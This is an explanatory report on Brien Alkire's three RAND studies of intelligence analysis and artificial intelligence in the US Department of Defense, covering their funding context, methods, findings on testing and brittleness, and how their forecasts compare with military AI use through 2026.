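# Brien Alkire's RAND studies on AI in the US Department of Defense

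## Brien Alkire's work at RAND and the setting of the studies

Brien Alkire is an electrical engineer and senior operations researcher at RAND, a nonprofit institution in Santa Monica, California, that does policy research, much of it for the US government. Operations researchers use mathematics and structured analysis to help organizations choose between courses of action. Between 2016 and 2025 Alkire co-wrote three RAND studies relevant to intelligence work and artificial intelligence (AI) in the US Department of Defense (DoD). They cover the Air Force's intelligence analysts, DoD's readiness to use AI, and the likely direction of progress in AI algorithms. Since September 2025 DoD has also been called the Department of War, a secondary title under Executive Order 14347, and newer documents use both names.

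AI is a fairly small part of Alkire's work. According to RAND's profile, *Brien Alkire*, he trained as an algorithm designer and earned his doctorate at the University of California, Los Angeles, where he has also lectured. His academic concentrations were optimization, signal processing and communications. Before RAND, he worked as an engineer on systems, software and circuits with defense and commercial applications, according to *Dr. Brien Alkire* from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress.

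At RAND he has worked on military space, electronic warfare (such as jamming an enemy's radars and radio links), and command and control, which is how commanders gather information and direct their forces. He developed a tabletop exercise to judge how well a command organization would hold up under attack or disruption, and he has led wargames. RAND credits him with more than sixty peer-reviewed reports and highlights eight, ranging from a 2010 study of Navy drones to a 2025 model of missile jamming. Only one of the eight, the 2025 survey of algorithms, is mainly about AI. The list omits the 2019 study of DoD's readiness, the best known of the three.

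### Who pays for RAND's defense research

Much of this work comes from federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which are research organizations run by contractors and supported by federal agencies over many years. They meet needs that neither an agency's own staff nor an ordinary contractor could meet as well. RAND operates four, all of which produce studies and analysis rather than work as laboratories. The Arroyo Center serves the Army, and Project AIR FORCE serves the Air Force. The National Defense Research Institute serves the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands, the Navy, the Marine Corps and the defense agencies. The fourth center serves the Department of Homeland Security.

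RAND's federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) are small compared with the system as a whole. *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (Gallo, 2026), a Congressional Research Service report, lists their spending of federal research money in fiscal 2024 as $47.8 million for Project AIR FORCE, $71.5 million for the National Defense Research Institute and $37.7 million for the Arroyo Center. With the homeland security center, the total comes to about $235 million, less than one percent of the more than $31 billion that went to all 41 FFRDCs that year. Most of the rest goes to laboratories and engineering centers.

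A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) may see sensitive government data and suppliers' proprietary data that other contractors cannot. In return, federal rules require it to be objective and independent, to stay free of organizational conflicts of interest, and to disclose its activities fully to its sponsor. It may not use its privileged access to compete with private firms for federal research contracts.

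RAND's independence has limits, though. DoD's primary sponsor must approve every piece of FFRDC work before it goes on contract, so the client has a large say in what the researchers study, even where it has none in what they conclude. The relationships are also long. RAND has run Project AIR FORCE since 1946, and Gallo reports that members of Congress and the Government Accountability Office have criticized the award of such contracts without competition. The usual defense is that long contracts attract good staff and let them learn the agency's problems in depth. Both points seem fair. The researchers probably know DoD better than most outsiders could, but RAND has a lasting interest in keeping DoD as a client.

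According to RAND's *How We're Funded*, more than 380 clients, grantmakers and donors support the institution, and philanthropy pays for research on questions that no client has asked. For example, a RAND center initiated *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race*, a paper on competition with China, and financed it from operating income and gifts.

### The three studies and their authors

*Leveraging the Past to Prepare for the Future of Air Force Intelligence* (Alkire, Tingstad and colleagues, 2016) drew lessons from past operations to advise the Air Force on its intelligence analysts. Alkire is the first of fifteen authors, and the report's number, RR-1330-AF, identifies it as Air Force work. *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) assessed how well DoD was placed to use AI, relying mainly on interviews and historical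 case studies. Alkire is the fourth of twenty-four authors, and DoD's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) sponsored the study. *Algorithmic Advancement in Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Alkire and Ahmadi, 2025) reviewed the technical record of how algorithms improve and projected possible future advances. Alkire is the second of three authors, and RAND's summary lists no sponsor.

Alkire is the only person who worked on all three studies, but that does not make their conclusions his. The 2019 team included specialists in control theory, machine learning, game theory, software engineering and quantum physics, along with people who knew military purchasing, personnel management and organizational change. Tarraf and colleagues write as "we" and take joint responsibility for the assessment. When they judge that DoD manages its data badly, for example, a reader cannot tell whether Alkire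 drafted the passage, argued for it or accepted it. The same is true of the 2016 study, even though he is listed first.

### Machine learning and deep learning

Two of the studies assume some familiarity with machine learning, a family of methods in which a program finds patterns in data instead of following rules written by a person. To build software that flags vehicles in drone video for the Air Force, for example, a programmer would collect thousands of frames in which people have already marked whether a vehicle appears, and have the computer work out a rule that reproduces those marks. Writing the rule by hand would probably fail, because the programmer would have to describe what a vehicle looks like from above in every light and at every angle.

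The marks are labels, and the frames and their marks together make up a labeled data set. Learning from labels is called supervised learning. The model is a mathematical function f with many adjustable numbers, called parameters and usually written together as θ. Given a frame x, it returns an output f(x; θ). Training means searching for the values of θ that bring the model's outputs as close as possible to the labels. Formally, the goal is to minimize the average of L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ) over all the frames, where yᵢ is the correct label for frame xᵢ and L measures how wrong an output is. This is an optimization problem, and Alkire trained in the mathematics of optimization.

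After training, the developers fix the parameters and run the model on unlabeled frames, a step called inference. The model becomes useful at this step, since people already knew the answers for the training frames. It works well when the new frames resemble the old ones. A model trained on desert footage may do poorly over a snowy forest, and its users couldn't tell this from a good training score.

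Deep learning is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. Each layer performs simple calculations on the results of the layer before. In an image model, the early layers typically come to respond to edges and textures, and later ones to parts of objects and then whole objects. The network learns these patterns in training, without anyone specifying them. Tarraf and colleagues explain that such complex models typically need large labeled data sets and a great deal of computing power to train, while inference takes much less. They add that the two phases usually alternate, because developers have to retrain a model to improve or even maintain its performance.

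The team also explained that the "learning" in both terms takes place offline, on stored data. Contrary to a common misunderstanding, a model in the field does not ordinarily keep learning from new data, and the team placed systems that do so in the distant future. Whenever conditions change, somebody must therefore gather new data, label it, retrain the model and check it again.

Large language models depend less on hand labeling because in the first stage of training they learn to predict the next word of a text, and the right answer is already in the text. Training and inference are still separate steps with separate costs, which matters for policy. In early 2025 Price and Alkire wrote a commentary on DeepSeek, a Chinese firm whose R1 language model had become one of the strongest in the world at a lower cost than its American rivals. RAND's *What DeepSeek Means for AI Competition* (2025)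 summarizes their argument that US limits on China's access to chips had pushed Chinese firms to get more out of their hardware, which lowered the cost of both training and inference.

### How the 2019 study came about

The 2019 study has the most complicated background of the three, which explains much of what the authors did and did not examine. DoD's research agency, DARPA, had funded AI research for more than five decades, but the department began to treat the subject as more urgent around 2018. The National Defense Strategy of that year named long-term competition with China and Russia as the department's main priority, and in September DARPA announced a $2 billion program of new and existing AI research.

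The Defense Innovation Board, a committee of outside advisers to the Secretary of Defense, had recommended a central, well-resourced organization for AI and machine learning, like the institutions that once secured the American lead in nuclear weapons. On June 27, 2018, Deputy Secretary of Defense Patrick Shanahan signed a memorandum establishing the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC). DoD tasked the center with delivering AI tools for important missions, building shared data and software, and spreading the use of AI across the department. Other parts of DoD were to coordinate with the JAIC on any AI project above $15 million a year.

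In December 2018, the center had just received its first director, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan (no relation to Patrick). He had a deputy and a small staff, mostly officers on six-month loan from the armed services. The number of posts rose to 75 for fiscal 2020.

The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2019, the yearly law that sets defense policy, took effect on August 13, 2018. In Section 238, Congress told the Secretary of Defense to name one senior official to coordinate the department's AI work. Paragraph (e) gave that official a year to complete a study of advances in AI relevant to the armed forces and "the competitiveness of the Department" in the field. Congress also asked for recommendations on how to organize DoD for AI, recruit and keep skilled people, set data standards, and share training data, and on what further legislation might help. The official had to consult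 experts in DoD, other federal agencies, universities and industry.

In December 2018, Jack Shanahan asked RAND's National Defense Research Institute to carry out an independent assessment "in the spirit of" that paragraph. The wording fit because he did not formally become the senior official for AI until October 2019. The team started on December 21. The original deadline of August 13, 2019 was too tight, and it moved to November 26 after a request from DoD.

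The study's most consequential choice, to look inward at DoD rather than compare it with China or Russia, came three weeks into the work. On January 11, 2019, Tarraf's team met the congressional staffers who had drafted the provision and asked what they wanted. The staffers wanted to know whether DoD was in the right position to build and buy AI, although Tarraf and colleagues concede that the statute's term "competitiveness" seems to suggest a comparison with other countries. They also wanted a method that others could reuse for other technologies. They already had plenty of catalogues of AI techniques and possible military uses and did not want another, though they would welcome some "myth busting." This is the team's own account of the meeting, but the JAIC also advised looking inward.

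The team took its central term, "posture", from this. In the study, it means how well DoD is placed to build or acquire AI, test it, bring it into service and maintain it across the department, not just in pilot projects. The team set out to assess the state of AI relevant to DoD, assess DoD's posture, and recommend changes. They chose not to settle on a definition of AI.

The 2019 study looked inward, whereas DoD's own 2018 reviews of its nuclear and cyber forces dealt at length with threats and rivals. In a later summary of the study, *The Department of Defense's Posture for Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues (2021) repeat that a comparison with other countries was outside their mandate. Citing the 2019 study as proof that the United States was behind China in military AI is therefore a misuse of it, because a department can fall well short of what it needs and still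 be ahead of its rivals. The team also did not ask whether DoD should adopt AI widely. They acknowledge that they took this as a premise from the statute and the Defense Innovation Board.

The study also did not cover ethics. DoD had asked the Defense Innovation Board in July 2018 to develop principles for the ethical use of AI, and the JAIC told RAND to leave the matter to the board, so the omission doesn't show how important the RAND team thought ethics was. The board held roundtables and public listening sessions in early 2019 and approved its proposed principles on October 31, less than a month before the team's deadline.

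RAND published the report in December 2019. Tadjdeh's *Defense Department's AI Posture 'Challenged'* states that the JAIC commissioned it. The JAIC was also one of the report's main subjects, and it had reason to welcome the central recommendation, which the trade news outlet Breaking Defense described as strengthening the JAIC. Frank Kendall, a former head of Pentagon acquisition from outside RAND, reviewed the draft along with three RAND researchers, although Tarraf and colleagues also thank two of those researchers for help during the study. These ties don't show that the recommendation was wrong, but they are a reason to look closely at the interviews and case studies behind it.

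## Lessons from past operations for intelligence analysis

The 2016 study began when Lieutenant General Robert Otto, who headed intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance on the Air Force staff, asked RAND what the service's analysts could learn from past operations and what new problems they would face. Since 2001 the Air Force had concentrated on irregular warfare, which includes counterterrorism, counterinsurgency and stability operations. By May 2015, 74 percent of its active-duty personnel had joined during those years, and many had little experience supporting any other kind of war.

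Intelligence analysts turn data such as drone video, satellite images, and intercepted radio and radar signals into knowledge that helps a commander decide. One analyst might have to judge within hours whether Taliban leaders are in a particular village, while another studies how foreign air defenses will develop over the next twenty years. Before an air strike, analysts work out how the enemy's system fits together and which parts matter, and afterwards they assess the damage.

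### How the team drew its lessons

Alkire and colleagues worked from a survey, interviews and published literature. They formed hypotheses from a first batch of this evidence and tested them on an independent batch. Of the 250 people who received the survey, 54 answered, or 52 according to the study's appendix. The interviews covered a wider range of people, including a former Secretary of the Air Force, an enlisted airman just back from supporting special operations troops, staff at the CIA and the National Security Agency, and people at NASA, Google and a television production company.

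The team entered hundreds of observations into a database and kept those that identified a problem to fix or a practice to repeat and had some supporting evidence. They excluded one expert's remark that the Air Force should make more use of open sources, because it was unclear whether it came from experience in an operation. The researchers then counted key words to find the main themes, grouped similar observations, and kept only what appeared in several independent sources, which left nine lessons.

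This method is more careful than picking favorite anecdotes, but it has weaknesses. The team grouped the observations by their own judgment and lacked the resources to verify the evidence behind them. They concede that the screening may have thrown out valid lessons that few people had noticed or that a source had described badly. The nine lessons rest on repeated reports from experienced people, and nobody measured how much harm each problem had done.

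Most of the evidence came from Iraq and Afghanistan, with other examples from Georgia in 2008, Libya in 2011, the crisis in Ukraine and several humanitarian operations. In Libya, the most important case for the argument, the American mission changed quickly from evacuating noncombatants to enforcing a no-fly zone and then to protecting civilians. Analysts had not prepared enough intelligence on targets, approval for aircraft with video cameras came too late, and the United States had trouble sharing information with its NATO allies. Major General Margaret Woodward, who commanded the air operation, called it a great success but warned that it should be a wake-up call.

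### Skills that transferred and knowledge that did not

The study's most useful idea is the distinction between process and context. Process means ways of reasoning, such as testing a hypothesis or guarding against bias, and context means background knowledge about the enemy, the region, one's own weapons and what the commander needs. Analysts who had changed jobs told the team that their reasoning skills carried over to the new job but their context did not. An analyst who can trace an insurgent network through its phone calls still has to learn how a modern air defense system works before advising a bomber crew.

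Analysts had lost some of the background knowledge needed for conventional war, especially those who directly supported operations. But the National Air and Space Intelligence Center, which studies foreign weapons over the long term, had kept much of its expertise. Elsewhere, Alkire and colleagues heard from enlisted analysts who didn't know enough about the American weapons that a conventional war would involve to tell which analysis would help.

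Roles in a major conflict were also unclear. Some analysts found out later that they had duplicated another unit's work. Others did not know whom to call for help, or had to answer questions beyond their training. The Distributed Common Ground System is the worldwide network of sites where airmen examine what drones and other aircraft collect. The Air Force's doctrine guide for the network added to the confusion because it did not authorize the network to assess bomb damage, although a large air war might require much of that work.

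Interviewees complained most often about careers. Promotion required officers to move between jobs and senior enlisted analysts to become managers, so both had trouble building deep expertise. The team also found that the Air Force made too little use of reservists and other agencies. The most consistently positive lesson was that conventional and special operations forces had both done better when they worked together.

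These gaps would matter more in a war with China or Russia. The team studied defense planning scenarios, campaign simulations and wargames, and concluded that such a war could go from peacetime conditions to full combat in days or weeks. Analysts had gradually adapted to Iraq and Afghanistan, but they might not have time to adapt again. They would also need to know more about operations in space and cyberspace. The scenarios are not public, so outsiders cannot check how fast they estimate a war would escalate, but the inference about adaptation is sound because a force cannot acquire years of context after fighting starts.

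### Recommendations on roles, training and exercises

The team made eight recommendations. They wanted a committee from across the intelligence enterprise to divide up the work, record who was responsible for what, and update that record every year. They also wanted new doctrine covering wars other than irregular ones.

The team recommended that the Air Force create a professional development program for analysts, set up mentoring, and give higher priority to some postings with other agencies. It also proposed sending instructors to teach short courses on space, cyberspace and critical thinking, because moving a few teachers costs less than moving many students. It called for exercises in which every unit that would analyze intelligence in a major war practiced its part. Only the recommendation on software bears on AI.

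### What the study held about automation

The main text of the study, including its chapter on analysis tools, never mentions machine learning or artificial intelligence by name, although the sponsor was already talking about both. In September 2015, the month the team issued its draft, Otto told a conference that the Air Force had to embrace machine learning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sifting Through The Data Stacks*. Alkire and colleagues wrote instead about "automation" and "tools", meaning software of any kind. Some of the software they covered, such as programs that recognize targets in images, now usually relies on deep learning, but the study does not assess that technique.

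The studies described the problem that would draw the military to AI. Sensors were producing more data than people could examine, while enemy air defenses would keep aircraft from collecting it in the places that mattered most. RAND had earlier warned that the Air Force would need 100,000 analysts for drone video alone by the end of the decade if people went on examining it by hand. That is more than twice the roughly 47,000 people in the service's whole intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance workforce in 2015.

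The team's advice depended on the kind of analysis. For single-source analysis, which uses one type of data, such as labeling the vehicles in an aerial photograph, the team recommended more investment, mainly in software that speeds up a person's work. They repeated an earlier RAND report's advice to "invest in technologies that help analysts do more" and leave alone what analysts already did well. Fully automatic tools tended to work only for narrow tasks, such as identifying ships with a particular sensor. People also distrusted these tools, especially after seeing one fail, and having a person check every result used up much of the time saved.

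Even so, the team wanted software to eventually take over the job of examining data as it arrived. Analysts did this themselves at the time, so doubling the number of cameras doubled their work. Under the proposed "on-demand" system, software would label and store all incoming data, and analysts would retrieve what they needed when a question came up. Their workload would then depend on the number of questions. This seems like a good way to cope with volume, but the study does not dwell on the risk of labeling errors. If the software fails to label a missile launcher, an analyst who searches for launchers will not find that footage.

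The researchers found only limited help in commercial practice. Television companies had good systems for storing and editing video, but they still paid people to watch everything they filmed. When the researchers asked about shooting footage that might go unwatched, one executive questioned who would pay for it.

For work that combines several types of data, the team recommended "user-driven analytics," in which the Air Force would give analysts simple graphical programming tools to build their own procedures, because nobody could predict which sources they would need to combine in the next crisis. The main example was Joint Enterprise Modeling and Analytics, a program in which analysts assemble a workflow on screen and share it with others. Senior Airman Zane Wright, an image analyst, had already created a tool for sharing intelligence with coalition forces in Iraq and Afghanistan.

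However, tools that units built for themselves usually stayed in those units. The team therefore recommended common standards as well as letting units build their own tools. It urged the Air Force to join a project that was giving all the intelligence agencies a shared cloud, a shared desktop and a store of approved applications. It also urged the Air Force to label its data in a compatible format, because each year of storing data in the wrong format would make the problem harder to fix later.

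All-source analysis, which uses all available information to judge what an enemy intends, seemed least likely to be automated. The team thought full automation was highly unlikely for the foreseeable future and cited an estimate that software able to predict an event such as a terrorist attack would arrive in 2030 or later. They expected tools that only assist with prediction much sooner, perhaps by 2020.

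Part of that ordering is now out of date. All-source analysts work largely from written reports, and large language models are good at searching, summarizing and drafting text, so software can now do much of the work at the level where the team expected people to be needed longest. Testing how well software judges an adversary's intentions is harder, because the cases are few and the answers often stay secret.

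### Later RAND studies of AI for analysts

RAND returned to the subject with different teams. Alkire is not credited on either of the main reports, but his 2016 co-authors Lance Menthe, Abbie Tingstad and Amado Cordova worked on the first, which dealt with the Distributed Common Ground System and explicitly discussed AI.

The first volume of RAND's *Technology Innovation and the Future of Air Force Intelligence Analysis* (2021) identifies the requirement to examine everything collected as a main obstacle. In the second volume, Menthe, Goldfeld and colleagues (2021) explain that routine tasks often kept analysts from the larger strategic questions raised by the 2018 National Defense Strategy. The routine examination of sensor data is therefore the natural work to hand to software, which would give analysts time to study future threats.

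Menthe and colleagues stress that AI and machine learning do not solve the problem alone. The Air Force would have to introduce them properly and pair them with analysts who had the right skills. The requirement to examine everything gives this point some force, because new software doesn't remove the requirement. If the Air Force bought faster tools and still required analysts to examine everything, it could fill the time saved with more video.

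In the second report, *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence*, Warren, Menthe and colleagues (2025) mapped how the Air Force does "sense-making", which here means combining several kinds of intelligence to find, locate and track targets. They identified the main difficulties and proposed ways for AI to help. They concluded that analysts can and should learn to anticipate an AI system's mistakes by understanding the limits of its training data. They also concluded that expert systems, an older form of AI that typically applies rules written by people, still have a role. They advised starting with AI that fits existing routines, to prepare the service for more disruptive kinds later.

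Two of their warnings complicate the 2016 advice. Analysts were tired of new tools, so Warren and colleagues wanted the Air Force to choose fewer and favor those that needed little extra training. Letting everyone build tools could easily make this fatigue worse. Warren and colleagues also feared that analysts who relied on AI would lose their skills, and asked for a plan to prevent it. The 2016 team had said that context comes only from years of experience. Analysts presumably gain some of that experience from the routine work that software would take over, and neither freeing them for strategy nor giving them better tools replaces it.

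### The limits of historical lessons

History is good evidence about problems that persist through changes in technology. In an appendix to the 2016 study, Colonel William Fry describes the Beacon Hill Report, a 1952 study that the Air Force commissioned from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The report said that raw information was already swamping the people who had to evaluate it, and recommended deciding first which information was essential. The Air Force has struggled with this problem for more than sixty years, so buying another piece of software probably won't solve it.

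Past operations cannot show how often a new program will miss a tank or mistake a bus for one, so the program has to be tested. The 2016 method also dropped observations that appeared in only one source, so a promising technique that only a few units had tried would probably have been left out. Past innovations can still help explain how organizations adopt new technology. Sweeney (2025) uses them this way in *Honchoing AI in the Air Force* and finds that the service's AI efforts have had difficulty becoming established. He recommends placing engineers inside units, giving leaders more authority and keeping talented staff.

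### Project Maven and current use

In April 2017, a year after RAND published the study, the Pentagon began Project Maven, its best-known attempt to apply machine learning to intelligence. The project set out to detect and label objects in drone video, which was close to the job the 2016 team had described for automatic labeling. Its director, Jack Shanahan, later led the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. He had commanded the Air Force's main intelligence organization when Alkire and colleagues thanked him and other senior officers for their guidance.

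After employees protested in 2018, Google decided not to renew its contract to work on Maven. In 2023 much of the project moved to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes imagery for the government. Maven has also expanded beyond video. The Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, combines data from many sources on a shared display, which commanders use to follow events and choose targets. NATO acquired a version in 2025.

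The Air Force has tested newer AI tools in exercises. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* describes a wargame in Las Vegas where software developers spent two weeks building AI agents for staff officers. The Air Force said the officers then made decisions seven times faster, but this was a test of command decisions, and speed does not show that the decisions were good. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* covers trials in 2025 where accuracy was a problem because models hallucinated, or presented false statements as fact.

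Access to data may be a bigger obstacle than the software. *Beyond Targeting*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined possible military uses of AI for decision support and found that much of the necessary data sat in individual units' slides and spreadsheets. The 2016 team's advice about common formats has held up better than its timetable for automation. In April 2026, the Department of the Air Force (2026) cleared for publication a new AI strategy from its Chief Data and AI Office. Warren and colleagues had wanted the head of that office to take charge of protecting analysts' skills.

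## Technical review of what machine learning can do for the military

Tarraf and colleagues devoted a chapter of the 2019 study to what AI could do for DoD and how soon. The congressional staffers had asked for myth busting, and much of the chapter deals with the mistaken belief that a technique which works in one setting will work in another. A program running in the Pentagon can recognize cats in pictures from the web because researchers have labeled plenty of pictures for it to train on. The team thought that recognizing missile launchers in satellite images during a battle might need a different technical approach and might not yet be feasible, though it may look like the same job to a user.

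### Four factors and three classes of AI

The team sorted military uses of AI by four factors. The first is how much control DoD has over the environment. An office in the United States is predictable, but on a battlefield the weather changes and the enemy hides its vehicles or tries to fool the software. The second is resources, meaning the data, computing power and communications available. A headquarters can buy more servers, but a unit in the field may have a weak radio link and no labeled images of the enemy's newest equipment. The third is tempo, or how fast the system must produce an answer, which ranges from days to real time. The fourth is the consequences of failure and the chance of recovering from it, since a clerk can correct a payroll error the next month but nobody can undo a missile strike on the wrong aircraft.

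Enterprise AI, such as software for managing finances, personnel and service members' health records, is at the easy end on all four factors. Operational AI is at the hard end and includes the Patriot air defense system, the Navy's Aegis combat system and Skyborg, an Air Force prototype. Mission-support AI is in between and includes logistics planning, internet monitoring and Project Maven, whose drones filmed in war zones while the processing took place in the United States.

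The factors are independent in principle but tend to vary together in practice, and only for that reason could the team arrange the classes along a line. The team warned that the classes have no neat boundaries. Operational AI also covers older kinds of automation, since Patriot and Aegis entered service in the 1980s, long before deep learning became practical, but the team's doubts concerned the newer methods.

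### Reasons for caution

By 2019 deep learning had made computers much better at recognizing images, speech and text. Programs using deep reinforcement learning, which learn by trial and error from rewards, had beaten champions at Go and the computer game StarCraft II. Tarraf and colleagues were less impressed by the game results because training such programs was very inefficient, other researchers had trouble reproducing the results, and it was unclear whether the methods would work outside simulations.

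Their main technical worry was that deep learning was brittle. A model could do well on ordinary test images and then fail on one that differed only slightly. Researchers had found many "adversarial examples", which are inputs altered, often too subtly for a person to notice, to make a model give the wrong answer. An enemy has good reason to look for them. The team wanted designers to consider such attacks from the start instead of patching the system later.

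Commercial developers had also built their models for commercial conditions, usually assuming that a classifier could connect to a cloud data center for retraining, which might be impossible for a unit under jamming. Large sets of battlefield images might not exist, and the team did not know whether artificial ones would be good enough. The techniques were also "somewhat artisanal", in that engineers often built a model by hand for one task and it seldom worked well on another.

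This last objection is now the most outdated, because developers adapt one general model to many tasks, often by changing only the instructions. The team had allowed for something like this, writing in a footnote that transfer learning, which reuses what a model learned on one task for another, might eventually solve the problem.

These objections mostly did not apply to enterprise AI because DoD could adapt products that companies already used. The team still expected that spreading it across DoD would be difficult, since the department would have to collect and share its data, build the infrastructure and retrain people. An office might not adopt new software even to save money, because spending less one year may lead to a smaller budget the next.

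### Precision and recall

Lisa Porter, a senior Pentagon research official, told a House committee in December 2018 that commercial search was tuned to put precision, the share of flagged items that are real, ahead of recall, the share of all real items that the program flags.

Suppose that a set of satellite images contains 100 real missile launchers and that two detectors search it. The numbers are invented.

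| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Objects flagged | 60 | 300 |
| Real launchers among them | 57 | 95 |
| False alarms | 3 | 205 |
| Launchers missed | 43 | 5 |
| Precision | 57/60 = 95% | 95/300 ≈ 32% |
| Recall | 57/100 = 57% | 95/100 = 95% |

Someone shopping online would prefer A, because missing 43 suitable products matters little and scrolling past 205 unsuitable ones is a nuisance. An analyst looking for launchers may well prefer B. It finds 38 more launchers but gives the analyst 240 more objects to check, or about six for each additional launcher. The extra checks are worthwhile if each takes a minute and an overlooked launcher can destroy an airfield.

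The argument depends on a person checking the results. If the software passed its detections straight to a weapon, B's false alarms could lead to strikes on trucks and buses. Developers can often trade precision for recall without retraining the detector, by lowering the score at which it flags an object, so this mismatch seems easier to fix than a lack of battlefield images.

### Why testing fell short

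Designers use verification and validation to establish that they can trust their design. Managers use testing and evaluation to check that the system meets its requirements, and the results also give users reason to trust it. Tarraf and colleagues grouped the four as VVT&E and judged that the state of the art was "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications", particularly safety-critical ones. They added that the problem was not unique to DoD.

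One of the two main ways engineers verified safety-critical control systems was formal proof, which means describing the system mathematically and showing that it can never enter a forbidden state. The team called this elegant but said that it typically did not scale to large systems. Image recognition is also hard to verify this way because nobody can write down exactly which arrangements of pixels show a missile launcher, so there is no complete statement to prove.

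Simulation can handle larger systems, but it is hard to say how much confidence the results justify. If a system passes n independent trials without a failure, its failure rate is below 3/n with about 95 percent confidence. A thousand clean runs would support a rate below 0.3 percent, but only if the simulated situations resemble the real ones. Neither proofs nor simulations cover conditions the engineers did not think to include. Machine learning also requires someone to verify the training data, and the team conceded that it was not yet clear what that would involve.

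Several people in industry suggested monitoring the system in use instead. The team pointed out that this works only if someone can detect a fault early enough, the consequences are manageable, and the operators can take the system offline. An online store can usually meet these conditions, but a ship under missile attack may not, because its crew has seconds to notice the fault and cannot safely switch off the defenses.

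### Testing and reliability since 2019

The problem remained four years later, when a National Academies committee found in *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) that the Air Force tested AI largely through ad hoc procedures. The service traditionally tests a weapon during development and again under operational conditions, but the committee saw no clear line between these stages for AI. Each retraining can change a model's behavior, so earlier test results may no longer apply. The committee also found that testers often had trouble identifying which requirements to test against.

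DoD has since produced guidance, including the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). The responsible office's web page, *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, still describes the methods and tools as emerging. In April 2025, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that DoD's first AI chief believed the military would have to overhaul how it tests technology.

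Staffing is a problem too. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the Pentagon's independent operational test office in 2026. According to Legis1's summary of the review, the office had 173 weapon programs on its list and a depleted workforce. GAO also noted that one fast-track purchasing route lies outside the office's formal mandate, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. These findings concern weapons in general, but AI systems need more repeated testing than most. The Pentagon office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

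The models are far more capable than they were in 2019 but still inconsistent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8 percent on a stricter score that required them to succeed consistently.

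Part of that drop is expected, because a system that is right 97 percent of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right about 89 percent of the time (0.97⁴ ≈ 0.885). But the five models also scored 100 percent when one success within a family was enough, so they had the ability but did not apply it reliably. Military testers could therefore approve a model after one good answer and then see it fail on a nearly identical question.

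Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with pictures than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also showed consistent weaknesses.

Neither test used military images, and a detector trained only to find launchers might do better at that job than a general model. Kelly and colleagues also built their questions from ones that at least one model had already failed, so the set is harder for models than a random selection of easy questions. Still, the results suggest that the 2019 worry about brittleness remains justified for images, the kind of data Maven began with.

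### The 2019 forecast and military use in 2026

As a rule of thumb, Tarraf and colleagues expected that DoD could use some enterprise AI at scale within five years, mission-support AI in five to ten years, and operational AI after more than ten. Counting from December 2019, the five-year mark is December 2024 and the ten-year mark is December 2029.

The forecast assumed adequate investment in all three classes from the start, along with spending on infrastructure and testing. That assumption makes the forecast hard to refute, because a defender could blame any delay on a lack of money. The team also said that individual systems could arrive sooner, especially in digital fields such as electronic warfare, or where a flawed system would be better than none. They warned that breakthroughs in AI are hard to predict.

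Mission-support AI has come into use roughly on schedule. Every US combatant command uses the Maven Smart System to analyze intelligence and operations data, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). The Pentagon's AI chief said that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems and was spreading into logistics, readiness, supply chains and budgeting.

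Progress on enterprise AI has been more mixed, even though its five years are over. DoD's guidance on AI-assisted software development took effect only in September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). A month later, the department was launching a pilot program that uses AI to manage classified information (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). As the team had warned, mature technology evidently does not guarantee quick adoption. The team had also expected enterprise AI to prepare DoD for the harder uses, but the reverse has also happened with Maven, which was built for intelligence and now handles budget data.

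Operational AI is the hardest to judge. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report that Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East, used Anthropic's language model Claude through Maven during Operation Epic Fury. They conclude that AI is now central to American warfighting.

That use in war came years before the ten-year mark, but it does not fit neatly into any of the three classes. A large language model normally runs in a data center with plenty of computing power, as enterprise AI does, but a mistake during a combat operation could kill people, as with operational AI. Because the case combines traits of two classes, the four factors describe it better than the classes do.

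It also differs from a weapon that must recognize targets on its own with little computing power and no connection to a data center. The 2019 forecast for that kind of system has not yet been confirmed or refuted. In 2025, the Air Force was still testing whether AI was ready to help with targeting decisions, and an official quoted in Osborn (2026), *Air Force AI shortens targeting attack from 10 minutes to 10 seconds*, said the results were positive to varying degrees. More broadly, researchers are only beginning to understand how AI will change warfighting, according to a summary of another RAND report, Burdette (2026), *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*.

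### The 2025 survey of algorithms

The 2019 team had noted that deep learning's need for large amounts of data might not last. In the 2025 survey, Price and colleagues examined how that need could change. To project the near future of AI, they studied how new algorithms had appeared in numerical analysis, operations research and computer science, and what counted as an improvement in those fields. These fields have decades of results, whereas the transformer, the design that underlies most large language models, dates only from 2017, so there is a risk that progress in AI may not follow the same pattern.

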